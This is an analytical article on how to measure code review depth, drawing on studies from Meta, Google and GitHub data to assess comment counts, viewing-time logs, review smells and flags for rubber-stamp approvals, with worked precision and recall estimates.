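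Other studies may have the same problem. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports that Haider and Zimmermann found twelve themes in 19,450 inline comments on agent pull requests. AIDev's detailed subset has the same total number of inline comments, which suggests that the themes partly describe what bots write.

#### Commands and the people who launch agents

Commands matter mainly on agent pull requests, where they make up about a quarter of human comments according to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*. Farrag (2026) found in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* that 33.7% of the comments that opened inline threads on Copilot's pull requests addressed an agent by name, compared with less than 4% for each of the other five agents in the study. Removing commands therefore affects Copilot's comment count far more than that of Codex, whose users often give instructions in their own development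 environment. Farrag left these comments out of the main analysis but also reported the results with them included, because some contain real review findings.

Removing the author's comments also creates an imbalance between agents, because Copilot opens pull requests from its own account and Codex opens them from the developer's. A script that does this keeps a developer's comments on a change they requested from Copilot, but discards the same comments if they used Codex. In Farrag's data, people identified as having assigned or requested the work wrote 61.5% of the comments on Copilot's pull requests. A comparison between the two agents could therefore show a large difference in review comments even if their users behaved identically.

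### Comments that lead to a change

Comment counts give a discovered bug the same weight as a remark about spacing, so researchers have tried to measure what comments contain or achieve. According to *Characterizing the Usefulness of Code Review Comments in Scientific Software* (2026), Pangsakulyanont and colleagues in 2014 called a comment useful if it closely matched the author's description of the resulting commit. A year later, Bosu and colleagues proposed a definition based on what happened to the code.

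Researchers first asked seven Microsoft developers to rate 145 comments on their own changes. The developers found almost 69% at least somewhat useful. They valued comments that identified defects or cases the code didn't handle, and usually saw no use in praise, false alarms or questions from reviewers trying to understand the code. Useful comments were often followed by an edit nearby. The researchers tried distances of up to ten lines and got the best results by looking for edits within one line of the commented code. Of the comments followed by such an edit, 88% were useful, and this rule found 78% of all useful comments.

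They then trained a classifier that combined this rule with other information, such as whether someone had marked the thread as resolved. Five developers checked its results on 125 comments they had received, and considered 97 of the comments useful. The classifier labelled 105 useful and was right about 91 of those, or 87%. This is only a moderate improvement over labelling every comment useful, which would have been right 78% of the time.

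The classifier labelled 65.5% of about 1.5 million comments from five Microsoft projects as useful. The share was 65% to 71% for reviewers who had reviewed the file before, but 32% to 37% for those who hadn't. It also fell as the number of files in a change grew. The researchers suggest that reviewers may look at large changes only superficially, which leads to more false alarms and questions.

*Hold On! Is My Feedback Useful?* (2025) notes that most later work also treats a comment as useful if it triggers a change in the code. But this measures the comment's value to the author, which can differ from the reviewer's effort. For example, a new colleague who reads the whole diff and asks four questions about it scores 0% if none of them leads to a code change, while a reviewer whose only comment gets a missing space fixed scores 100%.

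Coding agents may weaken the measure further. A human author can reject a mistaken suggestion, so an edit is some evidence that the comment had merit. If an agent tends to implement whatever it is told, even bad suggestions will lead to edits, and nearly every comment will look useful.

### Comments that name code outside the change

Another approach is to look for signs that a reviewer considered more than the diff. Farrag examined how often comments name existing code that the pull request doesn't touch. In one example, an agent changed a file and the reviewer wrote "Use rootedParentOf util function." That function already existed in another file, so the comment drew on knowledge of the wider project.

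The study uses comments that open a thread on a line of code, and excludes those written by bots or the pull request's author. For each comment, a program then works through these steps:

1. It collects everything written as a name, such as a file path, a link to a file, or a function name formatted as code. It skips names that appear in the part of the diff under discussion.
2. It looks up each name in the repository as it stood before the pull request. It rejects generic words and names with too many matches, such as a function name defined in more than five files.
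3. It checks whether the matching item is in a file that the pull request had changed by the time of the comment. If at least one item is not, the comment counts as naming outside code.

Some matches will be coincidences, especially in large repositories, which contain more names. To estimate how many, Farrag looked up the same names in an unrelated repository of similar size, where any match must be accidental. This happened for 1.1% of comments, and for 1.4% in a second version of the control that used up to five repositories in the same programming language. The actual match rate was 6.5% of 92,042 comments on agent pull requests, so chance explains only a small part of the matches.

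In repositories with both agent and human pull requests, a program found references to code outside the change in 6.5% of comments on agent pull requests and 4.3% of those on human ones. This difference may not mean that reviewers of agent code consider the wider project more often, because the program misses many references, particularly when reviewers describe code in ordinary prose. In a check of 600 comments, it found an estimated 59.3% of the true references on agent pull requests but only 38.8% on human ones. Of the references it reported, 81.6% were correct on agent pull requests and 78.8% on human ones.

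We can use these rates to roughly correct each share, multiplying it by the proportion of the program's labels that were correct and dividing by the proportion of true cases it found. This gives 6.5 × 0.816 ÷ 0.593 = 8.9% for agent pull requests and 4.3 × 0.788 ÷ 0.388 = 8.7% for human ones. The true shares could still differ, because the estimates of what the program missed are based on only 21 comments, but the gap between 6.5% and 4.3% is no reason to think they do.

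Repository size has a clearer association with the score. On agent pull requests, the odds that a comment named outside code were 1.35 times as high for each tenfold increase in the number of code files. The rise was similar on human pull requests. Teams in large repositories will therefore tend to score higher, perhaps only because they have more existing code to mention.

It is also unclear whether naming outside code reflects deeper knowledge. Farrag expected project members to do it more often than other reviewers, but they did not. But the files that reviewers named were later changed in the pull requests almost twelve times as often as other files in the same folders, so the references were usually relevant to the work. Farrag doesn't present the measure as a test of review depth, and it would be a poor test of individual reviews, since more than nine in ten comments name no outside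 code and a reviewer may have studied the surrounding files without mentioning them.

### When an AI tool drafts the comments

Classifying comments by content distinguishes a thumbs-up or a remark about spacing from a warning about a function in another file, whereas a count treats them all the same. It doesn't help identify careful reviewers who find nothing to criticise, because they leave no comments to classify. It can also mislead if the person who posted a comment didn't do the thinking behind it.

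Reviewers can now ask an AI tool to examine a pull request and post its findings under their own names. Farrag identified 2,129 comments from apparently human accounts that were formatted like the output of AI review tools, with features such as severity labels or collapsible sections. They made up only 2.3% of the comments on agent pull requests, but 19.6% of them named outside code, compared with 6.5% of all comments. Excluding them would lower the overall share only to about 6.2%, but they could affect a single reviewer's score much more. The search also misses AI comments that lack this formatting.

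Suppose jonas-p gives the double-charging fix to such a tool and posts its three comments without reading the diff. Each comment names an existing function in another file, and mara-w changes her code in response to all three. He would score well on comment density, the share of comments that led to an edit, and references to outside code. The comments may also have improved the fix considerably. But his scores would be the same if he had spent an hour checking the tool's findings against the code before posting the same three comments.

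## Viewing time, workload and other signs of reviewer activity

If jonas-p posts three comments from an AI tool, GitHub can't show whether he read the diff first. If the online shop ran its own review tool, it could look up how long he had the diff open. Meta and Google both log this viewing time, and Meta has used it to watch for rubber-stamping.

### What a company's own tool can log

A company that hosts its own review tool can record what employees do on the page, including actions that never become part of a review. The table lists the main kinds of log and what each might contain after a careful or careless review of the double-charging fix.

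| Log | Careful review | Careless review | When they look the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diff open time | Long enough to read 162 lines | A few seconds | The tab stays open during lunch |
| Active time | Scrolling, clicking and typing over many minutes | One click to approve | The careful reviewer reads in a local editor, or the careless one scrolls without following the code |
| Files opened | The changed files and some that depend on them | None, or only the first | The careful reviewer knows the files already, or an agent opens them for the careless one |
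| Actions taken | Searches, comments, perhaps a request for changes | Only the approval | The change has nothing wrong with it |

Open time is the weakest of these because it includes every interruption. To get from open time to active time, the company has to decide which gaps to remove. Google does this with a system called InSession, which combines logs from dozens of tools. As Jaspan, Jorde and colleagues explain in *Enabling the Study of Software Development Behavior with Cross-Tool Logs*, it works in three steps:

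1. It keeps events that the developer initiated, such as a click, and ignores background ones, such as a scheduled job.
2. It groups events into a session if they happen on the same day, within ten minutes of each other, and don't belong to different tasks.
3. It counts the time from the first event in each session to the last.

Suppose jonas-p opened the diff at 13:02, clicked at 13:09, 13:13 and 13:31, and requested changes at 13:40. The diff was open for 38 minutes. The 18-minute gap after 13:13 splits the events into two sessions of 11 and 9 minutes, so his active time was 20 minutes. Removing the gap is correct if he was at lunch, but not if he was studying a difficult function without touching the mouse. A shorter inactivity limit would remove more breaks, but also more reading time.

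Silent reading can make up a large part of total review time. When Google began logging when the review page gained or lost focus, measured review activity rose by about two hours per engineer per week, although engineers had not necessarily started reading more. A company that compares viewing times from before and after such a change would see an apparent improvement caused by the new logging.

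To check the results, the researchers asked 25 engineers to keep a diary for a day. Agreement between the diaries and the logs was 0.81 for reviewing time, on a scale from −1 to 1, close to the figures for email (0.84) and meetings (0.74). This is good evidence that the logs identify when people are reviewing. It is weaker evidence of how closely they read, since an engineer who skimmed a diff for ten minutes would also write "code review" in the diary.

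InSession also covers code search, documentation and a web-based editor, so it can include some reading outside the review page, but not a conversation at someone's desk. Automation is another problem, and Jaspan and colleagues mention personal scripts as a source of odd data. An agent that opens files through a reviewer's account could add activity without the reviewer reading anything. If the agent instead reads a separate copy of the code and gives the reviewer a summary, the review page may record almost no activity.

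Google's privacy rules prevent the team from reporting an individual's data without consent, and the team doesn't use the data in performance evaluations. The team can therefore use these logs to study how Google reviews code, but not to list suspected rubber-stampers.

### Meta's reminder experiment

Meta wanted faster reviews without encouraging people to approve changes without reading them. It reported in 2022 that the median time in review was only a few hours in early 2021, but the 75th percentile, the time within which three-quarters of reviews finish, was as much as a day. Engineers were less satisfied the longer their slowest quarter of reviews took, so Meta made the 75th percentile its target.

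*Using Nudges to Accelerate Code Reviews at Scale* (2022) reports Meta's test of NudgeBot, a program that reminds reviewers about changes on which nobody has acted for 24 hours. A model ranked reviewers by how likely they were to respond, and NudgeBot sent the most likely ones a chat message with buttons for starting the review. As a safeguard, Meta tracked "Eyeball Time", the total time reviewers spent looking at a diff, which it expected to fall if rubber-stamping increased.

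According to DX's *Accelerating Code Reviews With Nudges*, 15 teams first volunteered for a trial. Meta then let people opt out, reworded the reminders and sent them in batches. The main experiment lasted 28 days, with about 15,000 developers in the test group and 16,000 in the control group. Meta assigned developers in clusters, and those who had often reviewed each other's changes in the previous 90 days were more likely to be in the same cluster. If Meta had assigned them individually, a reminder to one person could easily have sped up a change whose author was in the control group.

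| Measure | Role | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average time in review | Goal | −6.8% (p = 0.049) |
| Changes taking over three days, excluding weekends | Goal | −11.89% (p = 0.004) |
| Average time to first reviewer action | Goal | −9.9% (p = 0.010) |
| Share reviewed within 24 hours | Safeguard | No significant change |
| Eyeball Time | Safeguard | No significant change |

Meta introduced NudgeBot, which sends reminders about changes that have waited a day for review, across the company. Eyeball Time, the time reviewers spend looking at a change, did not differ significantly between the randomly assigned groups. This is some evidence against a large rise in rubber-stamping, and it is stronger than a before-and-after comparison because the groups were random, but there may still be a difference that the test did not detect. Only about the slowest quarter of changes waited long enough to trigger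 a reminder. If reviewers spent 20% less time on those changes, and those changes normally needed as much reading as others, average Eyeball Time over all changes would fall by only 5%. A separate result for the changes that triggered reminders would be a more sensitive test.

### When viewing time rises for another reason

Later work at Meta calls the two measures TimeInReview and TimeSpent, which is another name for Eyeball Time. For the double-charging fix, TimeInReview is 240 minutes, but TimeSpent might be 20 minutes for the first review and two for the approval.

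TimeSpent is much closer to reading time, but an experiment in late 2024 showed that it can rise even when reviewers don't read the author's code more closely. In *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale*, Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues (2025) tested a tool that drafts code in response to a reviewer's comment. When reviewers could see these drafts, TimeSpent rose by 6.7% and TimeInReview by 5.5%. Engineers said they felt obliged to check the AI's code before accepting the change. When the researchers collapsed the drafts in the reviewer's view for a second trial, neither measure differed significantly from the control group.

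The rise in TimeSpent in the first trial isn't enough to show that reviewers examined the code more carefully, because they may have spent the extra time on the AI's suggestions. The same problem could arise whenever a review page gains something new to read, such as a long report from a review bot.

Viewing time and comments can also lead to different conclusions about the same experiment. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, describes two trials at Meta on changes that a model flagged as likely to cause an incident. In one, the treatment added a recommended reviewer and a warning that authors could bypass, while in the other, a new model chose the additional reviewer.

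| Measure | Additional reviewer and warning (15,794 changes) | New model for choosing the reviewer (5,372 changes) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer comments | +6.18% | No significant change |
| Reviewer Eyeball Time | +0.97% | +10.79% (p = 0.04) |
| Rejections | No significant change | No significant change |

The additional reviewer and warning deepened review more than the new model did when depth is measured by comments, but less when it is measured by Eyeball Time. The 10.79% result deserves some caution because the trial tested twelve measures. At the usual 5% threshold, an average of 0.6 of them would appear significant even if the new model had changed nothing.

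### Long reviews and conflict at Google

*Predicting Developers' Negative Feelings about Code Review* (Egelman, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2020) used Google's logs to measure active reviewing time. The median change received four minutes from all its reviewers combined, and one change in ten received 14 seconds or less. These short times don't necessarily mean that rubber-stamping was widespread, since 36% of changes had fewer than ten lines.

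The median change had between 10 and 49 lines. Reading that many in four minutes would mean a review rate of 150 to 735 lines per hour, which is near the range that inspection guidelines recommend. This estimate is rough because the median-sized change may not have taken the median time.

The researchers wanted to detect pushback, which they define as an author's sense of unnecessary personal conflict while a reviewer is blocking a change. They flagged reviews at or above the 90th percentile on any of three measures:

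- 48 minutes of active time by reviewers
- 112 minutes of active time by the author after requesting review
- nine rounds, where each batch of comments from either side counts as one (a later Google study describes the limit as more than nine)

They then surveyed developers about selected reviews, and 606 authors rated reviews of their own code. Of the authors whose reviews exceeded all three limits, 49% reported at least one negative feeling, such as frustration or a sense that the reviewer withheld approval for too long, compared with 7% of those whose reviews exceeded none.

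Long reviews were associated with conflict mainly when they also had many rounds. When a review had many rounds and took over 48 minutes of reviewer time, the odds that the author was frustrated were 21 times those for an unflagged review, after controlling for size and other factors. When reviewers and author both spent a long time but went through few rounds, negative feelings were not significantly more common than in unflagged reviews. Each fix may have brought new demands in the reviews with many rounds, while authors in the others may have received detailed criticism all at once and fixed everything.

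Viewing time alone can't distinguish these cases, and even the number of review rounds doesn't show who was right. A reviewer who objects nine times to the double-charging fix may be obstructive, or may be the only person who has noticed that it still charges some customers twice. Some code authors described their flagged reviews as helpful teaching, and each negative feeling in the survey appeared in only 6% to 11% of flagged reviews. Egelman and colleagues warn against using the measures to argue that a change has had enough feedback.

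The length of a review may also depend on who wrote the code. *The Pushback Effects of Race, Ethnicity, Gender, and Age in Code Review* applied the combined measure to more than two million Google reviews from 2019. For authors on the same team as their main reviewer, the odds of a flag were 21% higher for women than for men, after controlling for the size of the change, seniority and other factors. The study couldn't control for code quality, so it doesn't prove bias. But if bias accounts for some of the difference, anyone who treats longer reviews as more thorough would mistake that bias for thoroughness.

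### Reviews per day

Public repositories don't include viewing times, but they do show who reviewed what and when, so an analyst can count how many reviews each person completes in a day. Dozens of reviews in a day can suggest carelessness, but the count alone is weak evidence, since 40 reviews at Google's median of four minutes each would take two hours and 40 minutes.

The number of pull requests a reviewer approves in a day is more useful when combined with their size. If someone approves 40 pull requests with 12,000 changed lines in an eight-hour day, and did all the reading that day, their average review rate was at least 12,000 ÷ 8 = 1,500 lines per hour. Delaying each approval by an hour would make the individual reviews look slower but would barely affect this figure, because it is calculated over the whole working day. Some of the reading may have happened earlier, so a weekly total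 is safer. Generated files and repeated changes still cause false alarms. After checking one of 40 identical library updates, a reviewer may reasonably spend seconds on each of the others.

A rising count also needn't reflect a choice by reviewers. Meta added a feature that offers reviewers another change as soon as they finish one, and found that review actions per day rose by 17%. More recently, Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, reported that changes per developer had grown by 51% in a year and lines per change by 105.9%. This growth helped lead the company to automate some low-risk reviews. If both figures describe the same changes, each developer produced about three times as many lines (1.51 × 2.06 = 3.1), and reviewers working the same hours would have about a third as much time for each line.

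### Concentration of approvals

One person may give most of a team's approvals because they know the code best, or because everyone has learned that they always say yes. Researchers sometimes measure such imbalances with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone does the same number of reviews and approaches 1 when one person in a large group does them all:

G = sum of the differences between every two people, counted in both directions ÷ (2 × number of people² × average)

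Suppose one person on a team of five gives 80 approvals and the other four give five each. The 80 differs from each of the others by 75, and each pair is counted twice, so the differences sum to 75 × 4 × 2 = 600. The average is 20, which gives G = 600 ÷ (2 × 25 × 20) = 0.6. G would be the same whether the person with 80 approvals was a payments specialist who read every line or a manager who read none.

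Some evidence suggests that expertise contributes to the imbalance. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023) describes a trial with 28,000 authors at Meta, in which the software recommended reviewers with less work. Authors chose these reviewers when they had reasonable expertise, but often ignored the top suggestion. The trial found no effect on time spent reviewing. Bosu and colleagues found that reviewers who knew a file left more useful comments, which also suggests that sending most changes to a specialist can be sensible. But the specialist may become too busy to read them, and the daily totals of changed lines may reveal this.

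### Changes requested and repeated pairs

A reviewer who never requests changes may be approving everything unread, or may prefer to leave comments and wait for the author to respond before approving. In Meta's trial with the additional reviewer and warning, reviewers commented more and authors abandoned 13% more of their changes, but the number of rejections didn't change significantly. Paraspatki and colleagues suggest that the comments let authors decide for themselves to abandon a change. A team that comments instead of rejecting would have a low share of reviews requesting changes even if its reviews were strict. Similarly, a rising approval rate may reflect better code or weaker checking.

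The share of pull requests on which a reviewer requests changes is easier to interpret when reviewers handle similar work. If four people review random selections of the payments team's pull requests and request changes on about 15% of them, a fifth who reviews 200 selected the same way and never requests changes is unusual. The fifth reviewer's approvals would be worth checking by hand, starting with changes in which someone later found a bug.

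When the same reviewer often handles the same author's changes, the pattern can be interpreted in two opposite ways. Some rules for finding rubber stamps flag these pairs as "review buddies", on the theory that friends approve each other's work without reading it, but Meta's model for choosing reviewers of risky changes treats a shared history as an advantage. The score used to train the model gives 35% of its weight to the time a candidate has spent looking at the author's earlier changes and 20% to past comments and reviews between the two. Meta can check that the candidate spent time on those earlier changes, while GitHub's public records show only that the same person kept approving them.

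Team size affects how often the same person reviews an author's changes. With two developers, every independent review involves the same pair. In a team of five that assigned reviewers at random, each colleague would review about 25% of an author's changes. If jonas-p approved 70% of mara-w's changes over a few dozen pull requests, chance would be an unlikely explanation, but he might be the only other person who understands the payment code.

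## Approvals without comments and how to flag rubber stamps

In *Towards a taxonomy of code review smells*, Doğan and Tüzün (2022) catalogued seven poor review habits and looked for all except the rubber stamp in 226,292 reviews. Programmers use "smell" for a sign that something may be wrong, and Doğan and Tüzün call rubber-stamping the "looks good to me" smell, after the phrase reviewers often write when they approve a change.

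The habits came from 20 academic and 19 industry sources, and 32 experienced developers then answered questions about the definitions and cut-offs. The reviews came from eight open-source projects, four on Gerrit and four on GitHub.

| Smell | Rule | Gerrit | GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of review | Nobody but the author reviewed the change | 35.3% | 34.2% |
| Missing context | No linked issue or proper description | 32.7% | 34.3% |
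| Sleeping review | More than 48 hours from start to finish | 21.9% | 42.0% |
| Large changeset | More than 500 changed lines | 6.6% | 7.3% |
| Ping-pong | More than three rounds between author and reviewer | 5.8% | 3.2% |
| Review buddies | One reviewer handles at least half of an author's changes | 30.5% of authors | 5.1% of authors |
| "Looks good to me" | None | Not measured | Not measured |

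All 32 developers accepted the definition of a "looks good to me" review, in which someone approves a change without paying much attention, and 31 rated its seriousness at least 3 out of 5. But many doubted that anyone could detect it accurately. One said in an interview that they sometimes approve a change immediately because they find nothing wrong with it, and that the definition would wrongly count this as a smell.

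The review buddies rule avoids this difficulty because it depends only on who reviews a change. It excludes changes reviewed only by their author, and authors with fewer than 50 contributions, since someone with three changes could easily get the same reviewer twice. It then flags every remaining author who had the same reviewer for at least half of their changes. It flagged 150 of 492 authors on Gerrit but only 3 of 59 on GitHub.

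Doğan and Tüzün attribute the gap to the GitHub projects having fewer developers with enough contributions. That would explain a smaller number of flagged authors, but not a smaller share. Local habits may matter more, since the share ranged from 18.2% to 40.2% among the Gerrit projects alone. The unit of counting also affects the result. None of the six eligible authors in GitHub Desktop had a review buddy, but *Are code review smells and metrics useful* (Baciejowski, Garbala and colleagues, 2023) reports 7.4% for the same project, apparently as a share of pull requests.

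Like other measures of repeated author-reviewer pairs, the rule can't distinguish a friend who approves readily from a specialist. *Analyzing the impact of process smells in code review* (2022) found that reviewers repeatedly assigned by the same author have heavier workloads, but either kind of reviewer could have a heavy workload.

### How often a silent approval is a careless one

*Towards unmasking LGTM smells in code reviews* (Gön, Yetistiren and Tüzün, 2024) looks for LGTM smells by comparing reviews with and without comments. In a subset of pull requests from five large projects, 64.7% had comment-free reviews. When the researchers examined reviews by hand, they found the smell 3.5 times as often in the comment-free ones.

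This suggests a simple detector that flags every silent approval. To see how well it would work, suppose the 3.5 is a ratio of rates. If a share r of commented reviews are smelly, then 3.5r of the comment-free ones are. The detector would catch this share of all smelly reviews:

0.647 × 3.5r ÷ (0.647 × 3.5r + 0.353 × r) = 2.26 ÷ 2.62 = 87%

The r cancels out, so the detector catches about 87% however common the smell is. This share is its recall. Its precision, the share of flags that are right, is 3.5r and depends entirely on how common the smell is:

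| Smelly share of commented reviews | Precision | Wrong flags per 1,000 pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7% | 602 |
| 5% | 17.5% | 534 |
| 10% | 35% | 421 |
| 20% | 70% | 194 |

In the 5% case, the detector flags 647 of every 1,000 pull requests, and 113 of those are smelly. Its recall is 87%, but flagging 647 pull requests at random would catch about 65% of the smelly ones. Whatever the value of r, a flagged pull request is only about a third more likely to be smelly than one picked at random.

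A citation in another paper allows a rough guess at the true precision. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, a study of how people review instruction files for coding agents, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) cite two earlier papers on the "looks good to me" smell, one by Doğan and Tüzün and one by Gön and colleagues, for a rate of 18%. Doğan and Tüzün measured no such rate, so the figure presumably comes from Gön and colleagues. If 18% of all the pull requests in that study had the smell, the rate would be 24% for those without comments and 7% for those with comments. If the 18% instead describes a hand-checked sample with equal numbers of pull requests with and without comments, the rates would be 28% and 8%. In both cases, about three in four flags would be wrong.

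These results depend on how the researchers drew the sample. If 3.5 were a ratio of counts in a sample where the same 64.7% of reviews had no comments, it would be partly due to comment-free reviews being more common. The ratio of rates would then be 3.5 × 35.3 ÷ 64.7 = 1.9, and the detector would catch 78% of smelly reviews.

Labelling is a harder problem, because someone labelling an old pull request by hand can judge only from the diff, the discussion and the timing. If labellers treat missing comments as a sign of carelessness, the comment-free group will look worse even if its reviewers were just as careful. The 3.5 figure is therefore moderate evidence that comment-free approval and careless review are linked, but weak evidence of how strongly they are linked.

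Gön and colleagues also found that pull requests with comment-free reviews had more late commits, which authors add after the approval. Late commits leave some of the merged code unapproved, but they don't show that the reviewer skimmed the earlier code. They found no significant difference in how often the associated issues were reopened.

### How common silent approvals are

Two companies have published larger counts, and both sell products for the problem they describe. Graphite's *65% of merged PRs are approved after minimal review* covers pull requests merged by active developers from January 2023 onwards. Reviewers approved 46% of them without comment. Another 19% had fewer than three words of review text in total, usually a variant of "LGTM", a thumbs-up or a thank-you. Together, these groups make up the 65%. Graphite advertises its AI reviewer at the top of the article.

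Reviewsaur's *The State of Code Review 2026* (2026) covers 77,949 merged pull requests from 261 active public repositories and finds that 62% of approvals contain no words. It excludes bot activity, documentation-only changes, library updates and trivial pull requests, which makes the figure more useful than one that includes them. Reviewsaur sells a tool that gives reviewers a summary of each change and a short quiz on it, so it has an interest in showing that people approve code they don't understand.

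Graphite counts pull requests on which nobody commented, while Reviewsaur counts approvals without comments. For example, jonas-p requested changes to the double-charging fix, left two comments and later approved it without writing anything. Graphite wouldn't count this pull request as silent, but Reviewsaur might, depending on whether it counts a reviewer's earlier comments. Of Graphite's merged pull requests, 16% had a wordless approval alongside other comments or requests for changes. Including them would raise its share of silent pull requests from 46% to 62%.

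Reviewsaur acknowledges that some silent reviewers discussed the code elsewhere, and says it isn't claiming that 62% of them didn't read it. Its headline still describes most review as "a click, not a read". Its most direct evidence of unread code is 509 approvals that arrived before anyone could have read the diff, fewer than one for every 150 merged pull requests. The true number of rubber stamps could be far higher, since this test misses careless reviewers who took a while to respond, but the data don't show that it is close to 62%.

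Commercial dashboards set warning thresholds for similar measures. Waydev's *Rubber-Stamped PRs %* measures the share of pull requests that received very quick, superficial reviews. Waydev considers up to 10% a sign of high-quality review, 10% to 25% acceptable, 25% to 50% a concern, and anything above 50% a critical problem that needs immediate correction. It doesn't give a formula for the percentage, or any evidence that teams in different bands differ in the quality of their reviews or code. If the metric counted every approval without comments, Reviewsaur's average of 62% would put much of public software development in the critical band. Waydev may use a narrower definition, but a team can't interpret the bands without knowing it.

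minware's *Rubber-Stamp Reviews* is more specific about the warning signs, which include approvals within minutes and repeated "LGTM" comments. Another of its signs is that reviewers often approve code they haven't read. That would settle the matter, but it is the very thing a team is trying to find out. minware offers three metrics for detecting the problem, also without evidence of how often they are right.

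### Whether AI explains the rise

Reviewsaur's most interesting result is that silent approvals rose by 8.5 percentage points in the same repositories between early 2022, before ChatGPT, and 2026. The company couldn't compare repositories with and without AI because 87% of those it considered eligible contain files for AI tools, and assistants inside a developer's editor may leave no trace in a pull request. It therefore compared repositories with their own past. In the 41 repositories with enough pull requests from 2019, 2022 and 2026, the typical change was −0.8 points from 2019 to 2022 and +8.4 points from 2022 to 2026.

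Reviewsaur treats the earlier period as a placebo. If review had been declining steadily for reasons unrelated to AI, approvals without comments should have become more common in both periods. This check is sensible and much better than comparing different repositories. The typical pull request also grew from 85 to 124 lines, which makes the result more striking because longer diffs give a careful reader more to comment on.

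However, the yearly levels for the same 41 repositories look less stable. The silent share fell from 56.6% in 2019 to 50% in 2022, then rose to 63.8% in 2026. The levels and the changes can both be correct if they are medians. Suppose three repositories have silent shares of 30%, 57% and 60%, and only the middle one changes, to 50%. The median level falls by seven points, but the median change is zero. The 2022 share was unusually low by the yearly levels, so part of the later rise may be a return to normal.

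The placebo also can't rule out other causes that began after 2022. For example, the busiest reviewers now handle 47% more lines, and a reviewer with a longer queue may write less whether the extra code came from AI or new colleagues.

Even if AI caused the rise, reviewers may not have become less careful. AI tools now review code as well as write it, and people have less to say when a tool has already found the routine mistakes. Members of the team behind Claude Code, a coding agent, write that Claude has reviewed and fixed most changes at least once before a person is asked to look (quoted in Willison, 2026). Agents wrote 71.6% of the comments that *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* counted on the agent pull requests in AIDev's detailed subset. A human reviewer who agrees with all of a tool's comments might reasonably add none.

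Reviewsaur's data might help separate these explanations, because repositories added AI tools at different times and their commit histories show when the files for those tools were added. An analyst could check whether approvals without comments became more common after each repository added a coding agent, compared with repositories that hadn't yet added one, and then repeat the test for review bots. If such approvals became more common only after the bots arrived, the more likely explanation would be that the bots took over routine comments. The dates would be approximate, since developers may have used an assistant for months before anyone committed a file for it.

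### Building a better flag

Flagging every approval that has no comments produces too many false alarms, but other pull request data can rule some of them out. An analyst can build the flag in five steps.

1. Leave out changes that need little review. This means removing approvals by bots, routine library updates, generated files and trivial diffs. A size limit alone would also remove a one-line change to a payment timeout, so sensitive folders should stay in regardless of size.

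2. Find the approval that applies to the merged revision. GitHub can dismiss approvals when new commits arrive, but Manji points out that it does this only where protection rules apply. If the last approval points to an older commit, the later code belongs on a separate list. The problem there is code that nobody approved, and the reviewer can't have skimmed code that didn't exist yet.

3. Decide whether the reviewer was silent, using everything they wrote on the pull request. Acknowledgements shouldn't count as comments, because they partly reflect local custom. The guide for the programming tool ESLint, ESLint's *Review pull requests*, tells reviewers to write "LGTM" when they have no outstanding issues. Anyone who follows it will never be silent in a raw count, however little they read.

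4. Combine silence with speed and history. The flag applies only if the review rate exceeds a chosen limit and the reviewer hasn't requested changes earlier. For a second review, the rate should use only the lines that changed since the first.

5. Compare the approval with others of similar size in the same part of the same repository. If reviewers always approve changes to a translation file within seconds, one more such approval isn't suspicious.

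The comparison in the last step is useful for explaining individual alarms, but the team should also track how many approvals exceed the fixed limit. A rule that flags the fastest 5% of approvals will flag 5% even if everyone reviews well. It will also miss most rubber stamps in a repository where nobody reads anything, because they look normal there.

The next table applies the flag to some invented approvals at the online shop, with a limit of 1,000 lines per hour.

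| Approval | Evidence | Flag | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| jonas-p approves the double-charging fix | Silent, but he requested changes earlier and only six lines are new | No | Probably |
| 600 lines of new code, approved in four minutes | Silent, 9,000 lines per hour | Yes | Probably |
| The same, with a thumbs-up | Silent after cleaning, 9,000 lines per hour | Yes | Probably |
| The same, by someone who helped to write the code | Silent, 9,000 lines per hour | Yes | No, if they already knew the code well |
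| 600 lines, approved unread after three days | Silent, eight lines per hour | No | No |

Adding a speed limit to the flag makes it more precise, but it catches fewer rubber stamps. Suppose 24 of every 100 silent approvals are rubber stamps, which is close to the estimate from Gön and colleagues' figures, and that 40% of those rubber stamps and 3% of the other silent approvals exceed the speed limit. The flag then applies to about ten rubber stamps and two proper reviews, so its precision rises from 24% to about 81%. But it misses the other 14 silent rubber stamps and all rubber stamps with a comment. The 40% and 3% are guesses, and a team would have to find its own figures.

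An analyst also has to decide whether to flag approvals or pull requests. If one reviewer leaves twelve comments and another then approves silently, the second may have relied on the first. An analyst checking whether anybody examined the code should therefore flag the pull request only if every approval looks suspicious, but one studying how reviewers share their work may want to count each approval separately. In Graphite's data, 8.4% of merged pull requests had several approvers and no comments from any of them.

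A comment on a pull request doesn't show that the reviewer examined all of it. Yang and colleagues studied 2,870 pull requests that changed instruction files, which tell coding agents how to behave in a repository. In 949 of them, a third, reviewers commented but not about the instruction file. Most of the pull requests also changed other files, which may have drawn the reviewers' attention. For particularly sensitive files, a team could therefore check whether anyone commented on the file.

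### Checking the flag by hand

Measuring how well such a flag works requires a sample of approvals that people have judged in some other way. The sample has to include unflagged approvals, because labelling only the flagged ones gives the precision but not the recall.

Suppose 700 of the shop's approvals remain after the exclusions, and the flag applies to 50. Two engineers label all 50 and conclude that 30 were rubber stamps. They also label a random 100 of the 650 unflagged approvals and find six more. Six in 100 suggests about 39 among all 650, so:

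precision = 30 ÷ 50 = 60%

recall = 30 ÷ (30 + 39) = 43%

Using the six directly would overstate recall at 30 ÷ 36 = 83%, almost twice the 43% estimate, because the engineers looked at less than a sixth of the unflagged approvals. The 43% is also uncertain. With six cases in a sample of 100, the true share among unflagged approvals could plausibly be from about 2% to 13%, which would put recall between roughly 27% and 67%. The shop would need to label several hundred unflagged approvals for a more useful estimate.

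Yang and colleagues provide a good model for labelling. Two people judged whether each comment raised a real concern about the instruction file, without seeing who had written it, and then settled their disagreements. Their agreement was 0.918 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what would be expected by chance. They found that 18.9% of human comments were rubber-stamp approvals such as "LGTM". They had excluded empty reviews, so a detector that looks only for missing text would miss all of these approvals.

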